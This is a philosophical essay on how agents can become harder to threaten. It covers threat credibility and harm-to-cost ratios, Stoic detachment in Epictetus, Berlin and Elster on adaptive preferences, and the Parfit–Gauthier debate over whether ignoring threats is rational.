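# Choosing Values That Are Hard to Threaten: Proposals, Protection and Moral Cost

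## How threats work and why some values are cheap to threaten

A threat is an announcement that one will cause harm unless a target meets a demand, where causing the harm would bring no benefit of its own. For example, a kidnapper (the threatener) gains nothing from killing a hostage. He gains only if the family (the target) pays, which it does because it loves the hostage. How much he can extract depends on what the family values as well as on what he can do, and some values let a threatener extract far more than others.

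Philosophers, economists and, more recently, AI researchers have asked whether a person or society could become harder to threaten by changing what it cares about or how it makes decisions. The idea goes back at least to the Stoics, who advised people not to become attached to things a tyrant could take. It is most attractive where no court or police force can intervene, as between rival states. But people mostly have good reasons for caring about what they do. No one would advise parents to stop loving their children, even though this would make them very hard to extort.

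### Threats, offers and warnings

"Your money or your life" is a threat when a robber says it, but would be an offer from a company selling a life-saving drug. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this example in its entry on coercion, which follows the philosopher Robert Nozick in separating threats from offers by a baseline, roughly what would have happened to the target in the normal course of events. A pedestrian who keeps her wallet normally walks home unhurt, and the robber proposes to make her worse off than that. A customer who turns down a package holiday simply goes without one, so refusing leaves him no worse off than before.

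Hard bargaining passes the same test. Negotiators often hint that they will walk away, but as Stuart Armstrong points out in *Extortion and trade negotiations*, this is extortion only if carrying out the threat would leave the victim worse off than the default.

People can disagree about the baseline that separates a threat from an offer. Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats a slave regularly and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer if the baseline is what the slave expects to happen, but a threat if the baseline is how he ought to be treated. Nozick's solution was to use whichever baseline the recipient would prefer. Tobias Baumann suggests in *Factors of extortion scenarios* that the default might be whatever an agent would do if it were just maximizing its own utility, but he concedes that the lines stay blurred. For example, a law that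 punishes people for failing to help in an emergency technically counts as extorting an egoist who would otherwise walk past. Anyone who wants to resist threats and still accept good offers has to tell the two apart, which is hard when someone who is routinely cruel can present a day without cruelty as a favor.

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) defined a threat as a statement that one will do, if a certain contingency arises, something one would then plainly prefer not to do. By this definition, a householder who tells a trespasser that he will shoot is making a threat, but one who says he will call the police is giving a warning, because he would want to call them anyway. A target gains nothing by training itself to disregard warnings, because the police will come whatever its policy is. Schelling also noticed that a threat in effect becomes a warning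 if the threatener binds himself to act before he speaks, because he has then already changed his incentives.

### Alice, Bob and the button

In *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, Baumann gives an example in which Alice and Bob each own $10,000 and each values every dollar equally. Alice can press a button that wipes out everything Bob has, but pressing it costs her $500. She says she will press it unless Bob pays her $1,000.

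If nothing binds Alice to her threat, Bob has a good reason to ignore it, because once he has refused, pressing the button costs her $500 and gets her nothing. So she needs credibility, the degree to which the other side believes a threat is real. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, Ellsberg (1968) listed four ways to get it: the threatener can bind himself irrevocably, put up a forfeit that he loses if he backs down, make the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational.

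Suppose Alice has bound herself, and let *p* be the probability that Bob complies. She gains $1,000 with probability *p* and loses $500 with probability 1 − *p*. On average the threat pays when

1,000*p* > 500(1 − *p*),

that is, when *p* is above one third. Bob has a different calculation. He may not know whether Alice is really bound, so let *q* be the probability he gives to her pressing the button if he refuses. Paying costs him $1,000 for certain, and refusing costs him 10,000*q* on average. He does better to pay if he thinks execution more than 10% likely.

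Both thresholds depend on the payoffs. If pressing the button cost Alice $5,000 instead of $500, she would need to be more than 83% sure that Bob would comply. If she demanded only $10, Bob would be better off paying if he thought the chance of her pressing the button was above one in a thousand, but for a demand of $9,000 that chance would have to be above 90%.

The two estimates may not fit together. Alice may think Bob is 50% likely to pay and commit herself, while Bob puts the chance of execution at 5% and refuses. She then presses the button, and between them they lose $10,500. This is an executed threat, which the threatener carries out because the target did not comply, and it is the outcome both would most like to avoid. In *Research priorities for preventing threats*, Baumann notes that perfect prediction should prevent it, since a threatener who foresaw refusal would make no threat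 and one who foresaw compliance would never have to act. But perfect prediction doesn't settle who wins. Alice might give up because Bob is visibly certain to refuse, or Bob might pay because Alice is visibly certain to press the button. Baumann finds no obvious solution even for agents that can read each other's source code.

The calculation also covers only a single threat. If others learn that Bob pays, they may threaten him too. If one payment leads to two more demands of the same size, and he pays those as well, giving in costs him $3,000 in total. Bob should then refuse to pay unless he thinks the threat is more than 30% likely to be carried out.

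Bob can make himself less exposed to threats in three ways, each of which changes a different part of the calculation. First, he can care less about the harm. If losing $10,000 troubled him only as much as losing $2,000 does now, he would pay only when he thought Alice was more than 50% likely to carry out the threat. If it troubled him no more than paying the $1,000 demand, he would have no reason to pay even if she were certain to act. Second, he can become less likely to comply, whatever he feels about the money. If there is a 25% chance that he complies, Alice loses $125 on average by committing to the threat, so she should leave him alone if she knows this. Third, he can come to dislike some harmless event as much as the original harm, so that Alice has reason to threaten that event instead. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* calls this added concern a surrogate goal.

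The cases below all use one or more of these responses, which differ considerably in the protection they give. If Bob cares less about his savings, he still loses them if Alice presses the button, but he minds less. If he refuses to pay, he minds the loss as much as ever, so he is protected only if Alice knows he will refuse and is deterred. If she misjudges him, he loses $10,000 instead of the $1,000 he would have lost by paying. If he adopts a surrogate goal, a threat that is carried out does no real damage, but he may still receive threats and pay as often as before.

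Targets can also defend themselves without changing their values. Bob might have a button of his own that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his. If he is certain to use it whenever she uses hers, then carrying out her threat costs her $2,500 and him $11,000, and she needs to be more than 71% confident that he will give in. Laws against extortion similarly deter threats by penalizing the people who make them. Baumann also mentions holding wealth in forms that a threatener cannot use, such as a doctorate, and concealing what one cares about. Changing one's values is worth considering where such defenses are missing or too weak.

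### The harm-to-cost ratio

Pressing Alice's button costs her $500 and does $10,000 of damage to Bob. The harm-to-cost ratio, which Baumann calls the threat ratio, is therefore 20. More generally, the ratio is the disvalue a threatener can produce for the target per unit of cost to itself, where disvalue is whatever makes an outcome bad according to a given set of values.

Baumann and Schelling disagree about how much the ratio matters. Baumann's rule of thumb is that extortion works well only if the ratio is above 1. He thinks Alice's threat would not be credible if the button also wiped out all of her own money, though he sees no fundamental obstacle to it. Schelling argued against this kind of test. Someone who threatens to blow his brains out over your new suit unless you give him the last slice of toast will get the toast, provided you know he has arranged matters so that he must do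 it. It is enough that you would rather give up the toast than face what follows if you don't, and how much he would suffer doesn't matter as long as he is sure you will give in.

Schelling allowed, however, that relative damage comes back into the reckoning once a committed threat can fail, and a little algebra shows by how much. Let Alice demand an amount *D* from a Bob who believes she will act with probability *q*. To move him she must threaten a harm of at least *D*/*q*. At a harm-to-cost ratio of *t*, that harm costs her *D*/(*qt*) to inflict. She breaks even when the probability of compliance is

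*p* = 1/(1 + *qt*).

With *q* at 10% and *t* at 20, this gives one third, as before. With *t* at 1, she would need to be 91% sure that Bob will pay, and with *t* at 1,000, a 1% chance is about enough. A high ratio makes up for doubt on both sides, because the threatener can come out ahead even if many targets refuse, and can threaten something so bad that even a skeptical target thinks about paying.

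The two quantities in the ratio need a common unit. The natural choice is to measure how much of a resource the target would give up to prevent the harm, and how much of the same resource the threatener would use to cause it. The ratio then depends on the target's values as much as on the threatener's technology, so two people facing the same threat can have very different ratios.

Someone who cares only about his own life and property can be threatened only through those, and he can guard them. But if he cares about suffering wherever it occurs, a threatener can use any creature within reach and choose whichever is cheapest to hurt. Suppose that Bob would give up $10 to spare a hen a painful death and that Alice can inflict one for 50 cents. The harm to Bob is again 20 times Alice's cost, and threatening a thousand hens is as large a threat as the original button. The button could never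 do more than $10,000 of damage, because that was all Bob had. With a million hens, however, the threatened harm is worth $10 million to him, if the millionth hen counts for as much as the first.

A limit on disvalue would remove that last condition. If no amount of suffering could be worse to Bob than losing $10,000, Alice could threaten him no more effectively by spending $1,000 on cruelty than by spending $500, and her ratio would fall from 20 to 10. Without a limit, the ratio holds steady as the threat grows, and rises if cruelty gets cheaper in bulk. Larger threats also need less credibility. A $1,000 demand backed by harm as bad to Bob as losing $10 million is worth meeting if he thinks the chance that Alice will carry out the threat is more than one in ten thousand.

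The threatener's own values matter too. Alice would lose little by carrying out her threat, partly because she does not care about hens. If she did, carrying it out would hurt her as well. Baumann therefore suggests that threats may be less feasible when people's values overlap, particularly if those who share a value also join in punishing anyone who attacks it. By the same reasoning, a concern that few others share is an attractive target.

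### What threats could cost a civilization

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on how good the long-term future is likely to be, Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill place much of their hope in trade between groups with different moral views. One group might want a pleasant, recognizably human society in the Milky Way and another might want as much happiness as possible in all the other galaxies, and both could have nearly everything they want. Threats could spoil this. In their example, which resembles the one with the hens, Bob cares a great deal about the mistreatment of animals and Alice does not, so she can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he gives her resources for purposes he thinks worthless. An ordinary trade leaves each side glad the other exists, but Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed,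 whether or not he gives in.

Alice could also threaten to destroy or withhold something Bob values. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry less about this because, as they explain in a note reprinted in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), a threatener can generally gain more leverage for the same personal sacrifice by threatening to cause a specific harm. Future agents may also be able to commit to threats more easily than Alice can. MacAskill points out in Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a summary of the essay, that some groups could modify or bind themselves to produce what others regard as bad.

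Even a small risk that threats are carried out matters if bad things weigh more than good ones. Suppose that carried-out threats use up 1% of all resources, that those resources go into the worst outcomes possible, and that everything else goes into the best. Moorhouse and MacAskill calculate that if goods and bads weigh equally, the future loses 2 percentage points of its value, one for the good those resources would have produced and one for the harm. If bads weigh a hundred times as much, the harm outweighs the good from the remaining 99%, and the future is worse than nothing. People might give bads such weight because they hold that suffering matters more than happiness, or because some terrible things take far fewer resources to produce than anything good enough to compensate for them.

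Threats could do damage even if nobody carries them out. Those with the best moral views may be the least willing to threaten others, and could lose most of their resources by giving in to threats. Moorhouse and MacAskill do not count on the law to prevent this. Existing legal systems forbid many kinds of extortion, but none has a rule that excludes every value-destroying threat, and it is not obvious that rival groups would agree on such a rule and keep to it.

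How vulnerable a moral view is to threats depends on how it adds up goods and bads. On an unbounded view, more good things always make the world proportionately better. On a view that is bounded above, value has a ceiling, and extra good adds less and less as the total nears it. Bounded views differ in how they count bad things. Some subtract the bads from the goods and apply the ceiling to the result, which is called joint summing. Others value the goods and the bads separately and then add the two values.

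How much a threatener can reduce the value of the future depends heavily on whether goods and bads are summed jointly or separately. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a future containing 10 units of good and 1 of bad with a future containing 5 units of good and no bad. Suppose, for illustration, that each unit of good closes half of the remaining distance to the ceiling on value, and that bads work the same way downward. If goods and bads are summed jointly, the mixed future has 9 net units and reaches 99.8% of the ceiling, against 96.9% for the future with no bad. If they are summed separately, the mixed future gets 99.9% for its goods and loses 50% for its single unit of bad, which leaves 49.9%. A threatener who can bring about that one unit of bad can therefore barely lower the future's value under joint summing, but can halve it under separate summing.

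The effect is more extreme on a cosmic scale. Suppose a view sums goods and bads separately and treats them symmetrically, and one flourishing solar system is enough to get more than halfway to the ceiling on value. Then in a civilization spread over 10²² stars, one star system's worth of bad things is enough to bring the total below half of what was achievable.

Moorhouse and MacAskill assume that executed threats take up a small but meaningful fraction of future resources. For each of the main combinations, they ask whether the future could still be "mostly-great", meaning at least half as valuable as the best future humanity could feasibly achieve.

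| Is there a ceiling on good? | How goods and bads combine | Prospect of a mostly-great future |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Jointly, bads not much heavier than goods | Likely |
| Yes | Jointly, bads much heavier | Unlikely |
| Yes | Separately, with a floor on bads at least as deep as the ceiling is high | Unlikely; net value zero at most |
| Yes | Separately, with no floor or a far deeper one | Unlikely; probably worse than nothing |
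| No | Bads not much heavier | Uncertain |
| No | Bads much heavier | Unlikely |

The "uncertain" entry has more to do with trade than with threats. Groups that each want as many resources as possible for their own purposes have little to offer one another.

These verdicts assume that threats are carried out, but Moorhouse and MacAskill do not estimate how often that would happen. They think the subject is important but say they have not investigated it in depth. Little public writing exists on it, partly because learning about threats can make them more likely, which makes researchers hesitant to publish. If the assumption holds, only one row of the table has a good prospect, and Moorhouse and MacAskill have doubts about the views in that row on other grounds. If value must have an upper limit, they think the least implausible option may be to sum goods and bads separately and set no meaningful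 limit on the bads, since one could always make a terrible world twice as bad by making it bigger. On that view, executed threats probably leave the future worse than nothing.

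## Ceasing to care about what a tyrant can take

The oldest advice on becoming harder to threaten is to stop valuing whatever a threatener can seize or destroy. In *The Discourses*, a record of his teaching from around the start of the second century AD, the Stoic philosopher Epictetus gives this advice to pupils who might one day have to face a Roman emperor. He knew such power at first hand, because he began life as a slave and one of his masters was Epaphroditus, the emperor Nero's secretary.

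### What a tyrant can reach

The argument starts from a distinction Epictetus draws in *The Handbook*, a short manual of his teaching. He separates our opinions, desires, aversions and impulses, which are our own doing, from the body, property, reputation and public office, which other people can interfere with.

In *On constancy (or firmness)*, a chapter of the *Discourses*, Epictetus argues that good and bad lie only in the will, the way a person judges and chooses. Everything else is material for the will to use well or badly. He applied this to his own losses. When a thief took his iron lamp, he reflected that he would buy an earthenware one the next day, and that the thief was worse off because he had become a thief for the sake of a lamp.

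If both steps are right, a tyrant has nothing good or bad at his disposal. When the tyrant threatens chains, Epictetus answers that he is threatening hands and feet, and when he threatens beheading, that he is threatening a head. The tyrant threatens the man himself only if the man is afraid for these things. The tyrant replies that he will use terror to conquer the man's opinions too. But in *Of the right treatment of tyrants*, Epictetus says that people's own convictions, not the tyrant's guards, frighten them. Someone who values his leg above all begs for mercy when the tyrant proposes to chain it, while someone who values his will more tells the tyrant to go ahead.

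By this reasoning, prison and death are not bad, so a tyrant's harm-to-cost ratio is zero however cheap his prisons are. The step about value is doubtful, because many people would agree that everything except their judgments is at the mercy of others and still think it terrible to lose a child.

The same attitude also makes bribes less effective. Epictetus criticized people who want what a court can give by telling how Epaphroditus sold a shoemaker called Felicio as useless, then fawned on him once he became the emperor's shoemaker. A Stoic has less need to tell threats from offers, because neither influences him much.

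Ceasing to care about what a tyrant can take does not stop him from carrying out his threats. When the emperor Vespasian ordered the senator Helvidius Priscus to keep quiet in the senate or die, Priscus replied that it was the emperor's part to kill and his own to die without fear. Lateranus, whom Nero condemned to death, flinched at a feeble first sword stroke, then stretched out his neck again. When Agrippinus heard that the senate had banished him but left him his property, he proposed going to dinner in Aricia, a town on the road out of Rome. Epictetus held up all three men as examples, but their outlook deterred nobody. He even remarked that Vespasian would never have bothered to forbid a meeker man to attend the senate, knowing such a man would sit there like a jug or say whatever the emperor wanted.

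Not caring about what a tyrant can take would deter him only if he knew the indifference was real, and anyone facing a tyrant would like to seem indifferent. In *On freedom from fear*, Epictetus invites the tyrant to test his power and see how far it reaches. A true Stoic would lose nothing he values in such a test, but someone who took up Stoicism in order to stay alive might be killed.

### Preferring health without needing it

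The Stoics called everything outside the will "indifferent", meaning that happiness doesn't depend on it, but they still preferred some indifferent things to others. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists health, wealth and education among the preferred ones, and sickness, poverty and ignorance among the dispreferred. A Stoic chooses health over sickness when he can, and doesn't think his life has gone badly when he can't. Epictetus says he would choose life over death and pleasure over pain. He compares the honors an emperor hands out to dried figs thrown to a crowd of children, and says he would eat one that landed in his lap but wouldn't scramble for it.

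The philosopher Katja Vogt points out in *Taking the Same Things Seriously and Not Seriously* that most of us make a demand on ourselves similar to the Stoics'. We expect people to take money and health seriously when they decide what to do, but also to see that a good life is still possible if they lose them. She calls this puzzling.

But a preference can still be threatened, so the protection may not survive. Suppose that Bob becomes a Stoic and Alice again threatens to destroy his $10,000 savings unless he pays her $1,000. Both the savings and the payment are now things he merely prefers to keep. If he minds losing any dollar a hundredth as much as he used to, both losses matter less to him by the same proportion, and he still does better to pay whenever he thinks Alice is more than 10% likely to carry out the threat. Detachment would help him only if it applied to his savings but not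 to the $1,000 she demands.

Epictetus seems to accept this. In one of his cases, a slave must hold a chamber pot for his master or be beaten and go hungry. Epictetus tells him to hold the pot if he measures his interests by food and beatings. He also says that he gives way to rulers wherever they are stronger, and that he will serve a tyrant until the tyrant orders something foolish or unreasonable. His example is the order to fetch Leon of Salamis, an innocent man whom the rulers of Athens wanted to execute. Socrates refused to obey it.

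For the Stoics, a person should stop weighing gains and losses once a demand affects their character. They held that virtue is the only good and that no amount of preferred things adds up to a good, so no threat can be large enough to justify doing wrong. Epictetus thought it dangerous even to make the comparison. When Florus, unsure whether to perform in Nero's shows, asked Agrippinus why he wasn't taking part, Agrippinus said that he did not even deliberate about it.

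Stoicism fully protects a person against demands that he do wrong, but gives him little protection against demands for money unless paying would be wrong. It therefore suits a senator under Nero better than a society whose rival wants its territory or resources.

### The inner citadel

Epictetus would let a tyrant take other people as well as property. He speaks of giving up children, parents and brothers, and in *Of the things which are in our power* he complains that our ties to a brother, a friend or a child weigh us down.

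In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, his 1958 inaugural lecture at Oxford, Isaiah Berlin described giving up every desire that others might frustrate as a retreat to an inner citadel, like a king pulling in frontiers that are too long to defend. But if a tyrant threatens to exile or kill the people someone loves, that person can become safe only by killing their own natural affections. Berlin compares this to a man with a wounded leg who cuts it off because the cure is difficult or uncertain.

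Berlin saw something of the same attitude in political isolationism and in economic autarky, or doing without foreign trade. Nobody can threaten an embargo against a country that doesn't trade, but such a country already goes without everything an embargo would cut off. Suppose trade with a neighbor is worth $10 billion a year to a country, and the neighbor demands $1 billion a year to keep the border open. If the country closes the border itself, it avoids paying $1 billion a year but loses $10 billion. That could make sense if it expected the demands to keep growing, or if it could learn to make the goods at home. A father who stops loving his daughter so that nobody can use her against him makes a similar exchange, but he has no way to replace what he gives up.

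Most of Berlin's other objections are about freedom. Someone who escapes an enemy by locking himself indoors may be freer than a captive, but he is no freer than if he had beaten the enemy. If freedom meant being able to do whatever one wishes, a tyrant could liberate his subjects by conditioning them to wish for less. And the logical end for a person who keeps destroying everything through which others can hurt him is suicide. These objections count against calling the retreat a form of liberty, but they leave its value as a defense largely intact. Berlin himself described it as a search for security.

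His charge about affection matters more here, and the Stoics had an answer to it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Stoic Ethics* describes their view that parents love their children by nature and that reason extends this concern to all human beings. A Stoic father can look after his daughter devotedly and give everything he owns to ransom her, because he has duties to her as her father and regards neither his property nor her safety as a true good.

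But suppose the tyrant will spare her only if the father denounces an innocent man. The Stoic refuses. Many non-Stoics would agree that he should, but they would expect it to break his heart. On the Stoic theory, nothing bad has happened to him or, strictly speaking, to her, because a person's good lies in their own will. Epictetus quotes Socrates as saying that his accusers could kill him but could not hurt him, and the same would have to be true of any hostage.

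Berlin overstates his case if he means that a Stoic must stop caring for his family. But I think most parents would agree with him that the Stoic gives up too much, because this father stays calm by believing that his daughter's death is not an evil.

The same belief would make a threat to torture strangers or animals ineffective, since anyone who held it would see the victims' pain as merely dispreferred. If the belief is false, people who adopt it will also care too little about suffering that no one is using as a threat.

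### Sour grapes and changes of heart

Berlin suspected that people come to such doctrines because other paths are closed to them. He thought the Stoic ideal must have had some connection with the fall of the Greek democracies to Macedonian rule. He called it a sublime form of sour grapes, after the fable in which a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour.

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster called preferences like the fox's "adaptive" because they have adjusted to what is available. Such preferences are a problem for anyone who judges a policy by whether people get what they want. By that measure, the fox loses nothing if someone keeps the grapes from him, although he thinks them sour only because he can't have them. Likewise, if a tyrant's threats had led people to stop caring about their property, he could seize it and say that nobody minded.

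Elster thought people could also shape their desires deliberately to fit their circumstances, which he called character planning. In a preface to the 2016 edition, the philosopher Richard Holton gives Stoic and Buddhist practice as examples that seem perfectly rational, whereas the fox is subject to a process he is unaware of and can't control.

The difference is harder to define than it looks. Ben Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that awareness alone can't explain it, because we form many harmless preferences, such as the desire for sleep, without noticing. A person's approval of the new desire isn't enough either, since a woman whose upbringing taught her to obey her husband may sincerely want to be rid of her disobedient wishes.

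Colburn proposes asking whether the real explanation of a preference works only if it stays hidden from the person who has the preference. Suppose a cinema flashes pictures of ice cream too briefly for anyone to notice, and the audience comes out wanting some. If they believed that the flashes were their only reason, they couldn't go on wanting it in the same way. Similarly, the fox can't go on thinking the grapes are sour once he sees that he thinks so only because they are out of reach. Character planning passes this test because the planner knows what he is doing and why.

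Two dissidents might stop caring about friends whom the police could arrest. One gradually finds his friends tedious and would indignantly deny that fear had anything to do with it. The other says openly that he has trained himself not to miss them because the police could use them against him. By Colburn's test, only the first has an adaptive preference. Yet the second has also given up his friends under pressure, and their company was worth as much as before, so changing one's values strategically can be entirely honest and still have this fault. Colburn notes a related worry from the philosopher David Zimmerman that Elster's account cannot distinguish character planning from self-abnegation, in which someone with drastically reduced options deliberately roots out the desires that make him unhappy.

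The Stoics would reply that they change their values to correct a mistake, not for strategic reasons. If property and reputation are not goods, then someone who stops treating them as goods has corrected his view of them, and his safety from tyrants is a by-product. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Stoics believed that coming to know the nature of value would utterly transform a person. Epictetus cared about what makes people fearless. He observed that madness or habit can make them fearless in front of a tyrant's guards, and asked why reason and demonstration should not do the same.

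Elster gives the reply some psychological support. He argued that certain states come only as by-products of aiming at something else. Trying to be spontaneous defeats itself, and most insomniacs make things worse by trying to fall asleep. Fearlessness may be similar. A man who tells himself that his life is nothing, so that no one can frighten him into obedience, may still care a great deal about not being frightened. Elster was once more confident that people could choose their own characters, but he came to see the idea of being master of one's soul as hubris.

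But Epictetus was not always so strict about truth. He once said that if people had to learn from a fiction that external things do not concern them, he would welcome the fiction, because it would let him live happily and undisturbed. He immediately cited Chrysippus, an earlier head of the Stoic school, as assurance that the teaching is not false. Without that assurance, he would be recommending a belief for its usefulness. Like the fox, his pupils would then hold a belief likely to fail them once they saw why they held it.

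## Becoming someone who ignores threats

A father could become hard to extort without loving his children any less if he became unable to act on that love while someone was threatening them. This would change his decision procedure, the rule by which he chooses, but not his values. Derek Parfit (1984) argued in *Reasons and Persons* that it can be rational to make such a change even if it later leads to irrational acts.

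### The robber and the drug

Parfit took his first case from Schelling. An armed robber threatens to start killing a man's children unless the man unlocks his safe. Ignoring the threat would be irrational, but giving in is also dangerous, because the robber may kill the whole family to lower his chance of being caught. So the man takes a drug that makes him thoroughly irrational for a while. He reels around, telling the robber that he loves his children, so the robber should go ahead and kill them. When the robber tortures him, he cries out that it is agony and asks for more.

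The robber gains nothing by threatening such a man and may as well flee. He also has less reason to kill anyone, because he hasn't managed to commit his crime and the man is in no state to call the police.

In Parfit's *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, the drug has side effects. The man beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Unlike a Stoic, he still thinks his children's deaths would be an evil, so if the robber shoots them anyway, he will have lost everything he was trying to protect.

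### Escape from the island

In Parfit's second case, which involves a lasting change, two people share a desert island. Each is transparent, meaning the other can see how he is disposed to act. One turns himself into a threat-fulfiller, who carries out his threats even when doing so is worse for him. He has a bomb that could destroy the island, and he makes the other man his slave by threatening to set it off. He must leave the slave's life worth living, or the slave would lose nothing by refusing. The slave would gain nothing by killing the threat-fulfiller, because the bomb explodes unless the threat-fulfiller regularly dials a secret number.

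The slave can escape by becoming a threat-ignorer, someone who always ignores threats even when he knows this will be worse for him. The master sees the change and realizes that if he made another threat, he would end up blowing himself up for nothing, so he stops making threats. Parfit thought it would be rational for the slave to change in this way, because he takes a small risk and almost certainly ends a wretched slavery.

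Then, by bad luck, the master has a momentary lapse. He demands a coconut and says he will blow up the island if he doesn't get it. The former slave refuses, as he is now disposed to do, and they both die. Parfit thought that refusing was irrational, although becoming someone who would refuse was not. The refusal was disastrous for the former slave and helped nobody else.

### Is it rational to refuse the coconut?

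Parfit's main opponent, Gauthier, was more interested in promises than in threats. *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) describes two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart and who would both do better by harvesting together. But the farmer whose crops ripen first is about to sell his farm and retire, so once he has received help he has nothing to gain by returning it. His neighbor knows this and won't help him, so both harvest alone. The farmer would do better if he were trustworthy, and Gauthier thought that deliberating in a way that leaves people worse off like this can't be rational. He held more generally that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition worth having.

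A disposition can be worth having at one time and disastrous at another, so a defender of the view has to specify when the disposition must be worth having. Parfit considered three versions of the view, which he labeled A, B and C.

Under version A, acting on a disposition is rational if the person acquired it reasonably believing that it would make their life go better. The former slave reasonably believed this, so A implies that he should keep his coconut and die. Gauthier once accepted that conclusion.

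Version B requires that he still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made his life go better. He can have such reason even though he now knows that the disposition is about to kill him. Suppose it saved his life some time ago by making him refuse an order that would have proved fatal. Then acquiring it made his life go better on the whole, and B implies that he should refuse now. Someone might think death preferable to going back to slavery, so Parfit adds that a rescue party has just landed on the beach. The man can be free within the hour if he gives up one coconut, but B still implies that he should refuse. Parfit saw some appeal in staying true to a promise after it has become a burden, but no reason to die for a disposition merely because it was once useful.

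Under version C, the disposition must be making his life go better at the time he acts. He can now hand over the coconut. But C also lets the farmer break his word, since being trustworthy benefited him only while he was trying to get his neighbor's help. Gauthier wanted to show that keeping such agreements is rational, so he would have to give up much of what he was defending if he accepted C.

The robbery is also a problem for C. The father's madness is useful for as long as the robber is in the house, so C implies that whatever he does out of madness is rational, including beating his children. Gauthier answered that the mad behavior really is useful, because it convinces the robber. Parfit then supposed that the robber had watched the man take the drug and knew what it did. The beatings would then achieve nothing, but C would still imply that they were rational.

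Parfit thought that if the man on the island can't overcome his disposition, that might excuse him, but it wouldn't make his refusal rational.

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier had meanwhile withdrawn his earlier defense of nuclear deterrence, in which he argued that if it is rational to threaten retaliation, it is rational to retaliate. On his new view, a commitment gives someone reason to act only if keeping it leaves him better off than he would have been with no commitment at all. The farmer's promise meets this condition, because helping his neighbor in return still leaves him better off than harvesting alone. A single failed threat normally doesn't, because carrying it out leaves the threatener worse off than if he had made no threat. A general policy of making threats can meet the condition if the gains from its successes outweigh the losses from its failures. But it can't include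 what Gauthier called an apocalyptic threat, one whose failure would lose the threatener more than the whole policy could gain him.

Gauthier mentioned resistance to threats only briefly, as a possible rational response to people who make them, but his test has an awkward consequence for it. Suppose Bob's policy of refusing has spared him twelve demands for $1,000 over the years, and then Alice carries out her threat and destroys $10,000 of his savings. He is still $2,000 ahead, so by Gauthier's test he was right to refuse. If she had threatened something a hundred times worse, the policy would have left him far behind, and by the same test he should have paid. A threatener who understood this would make bigger threats. Bob could close this loophole only by refusing without exception, and Gauthier had said, in a passage Parfit quotes, that any qualification might reduce the value of being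 a threat-ignorer.

### Useful beliefs and true ones

Parfit and Gauthier agreed that people should acquire a disposition to ignore threats if having it would be best for them. They disagreed about whether the refusals it produces are rational, and what people believe about this can affect whether they manage to acquire the disposition. Gauthier thought that a government couldn't sincerely intend to retaliate against a nuclear attack if it believed that retaliation would be irrational. Parfit thought this too strong as a general claim, since someone can always take a drug that gives him the disposition. But drugs and hypnosis have disadvantages, and it would often be easier just to decide to ignore threats. People might manage that only if they believed that ignoring threats was rational, in which case they would benefit from believing it.

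Gauthier originally argued from the usefulness of his theory to its truth. He began with the ordinary theory of self-interest, on which an act is rational if it can be expected to turn out best for the agent. People would do better if they believed Gauthier's theory instead, so according to the self-interest theory, it is rational for them to believe it. Gauthier concluded that his theory was true. The philosopher Shelly Kagan pointed out in a letter to Parfit that the two theories contradict each other, so if the self-interest theory is true, Gauthier's is false. If the self-interest theory is false, it doesn't matter which beliefs are rational according to it.

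Parfit explained the mistake by distinguishing epistemic reasons for holding a belief, which are facts that make it likely to be true, from practical reasons, which are benefits of holding it whether or not it is true. Gauthier had imagined a demon who rewards people for false beliefs about rationality. Parfit supposed that this demon rewards the belief that nobody acts rationally unless he is called Bertie and is wearing a pink bow tie. Anyone who met the demon would have an excellent practical reason to acquire this belief but no epistemic reason. Likewise, if believing that it is rational to ignore threats would end a man's slavery, he has a practical reason to get himself to believe it, but this benefit is not evidence that the belief is true.

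Gauthier's best answer was that actions differ from beliefs. A belief is true or false however someone reached it, but he denied that single actions have to meet any such standard. He proposed calling an act rational if it is recommended by the way of deliberating that best serves a person's aims, counting the opportunities that way of deliberating opens up. He applied this to the philosopher Gregory Kavka's puzzle, in which a rich scholar will pay someone a million dollars if, at midnight, that person sincerely intends to drink a toxin the next morning. The toxin causes a day's illness, and by morning the person has already won or lost the money. Gauthier would form the intention and then drink, and he told those who thought this mad that it was mad not to be the sort of person who would.

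This reply has some force when the whole course of action leaves the person ahead, since most people would accept a day's illness for a million dollars. It is much weaker in the case of the man with the coconut, whose course of action has turned out badly. Under Gauthier's own revised test, he should hand the coconut over unless his earlier gains make up for his death. Parfit seems right about the island, and by 1994 Gauthier had moved some way toward Parfit's view.

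The philosopher David Lewis had made a similar point about nuclear weapons. He accepted that a country could rationally intend to retaliate but denied that retaliating would be rational. Gauthier objected that nobody can consistently accept a policy and reject the acts it requires. Parfit replied that the intention or disposition is enough for such a policy to succeed, and that the acts are unwelcome side effects. A society that took this view would know, when a threat came, that it would do better to give in. It would therefore need something to hold it to its policy, such as the laws some governments have passed against paying ransoms.

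### What the protection depends on

On Parfit's island, everyone can see everyone else's dispositions. Elsewhere, someone who ignores threats has to convince others that they do, as a Stoic facing a tyrant must, and this gets harder as more people pretend to ignore threats.

The slave must also make the change before the master has prepared for it. He goes free because the master, foolishly in Parfit's view, never threatened to ignore such a change. If the master had already bound himself to set off the bomb whenever the slave disobeyed, for whatever reason, becoming a threat-ignorer would have got the slave killed.

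Some threateners have another reason to carry out a threat. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that doing so can win a gangster respect and make his later threats more credible, though Baumann expects that the effect on reputation usually hurts the threatener. A gangster with ten more shopkeepers to threaten may be willing to burn down the first shop even if he knows its owner will never pay.

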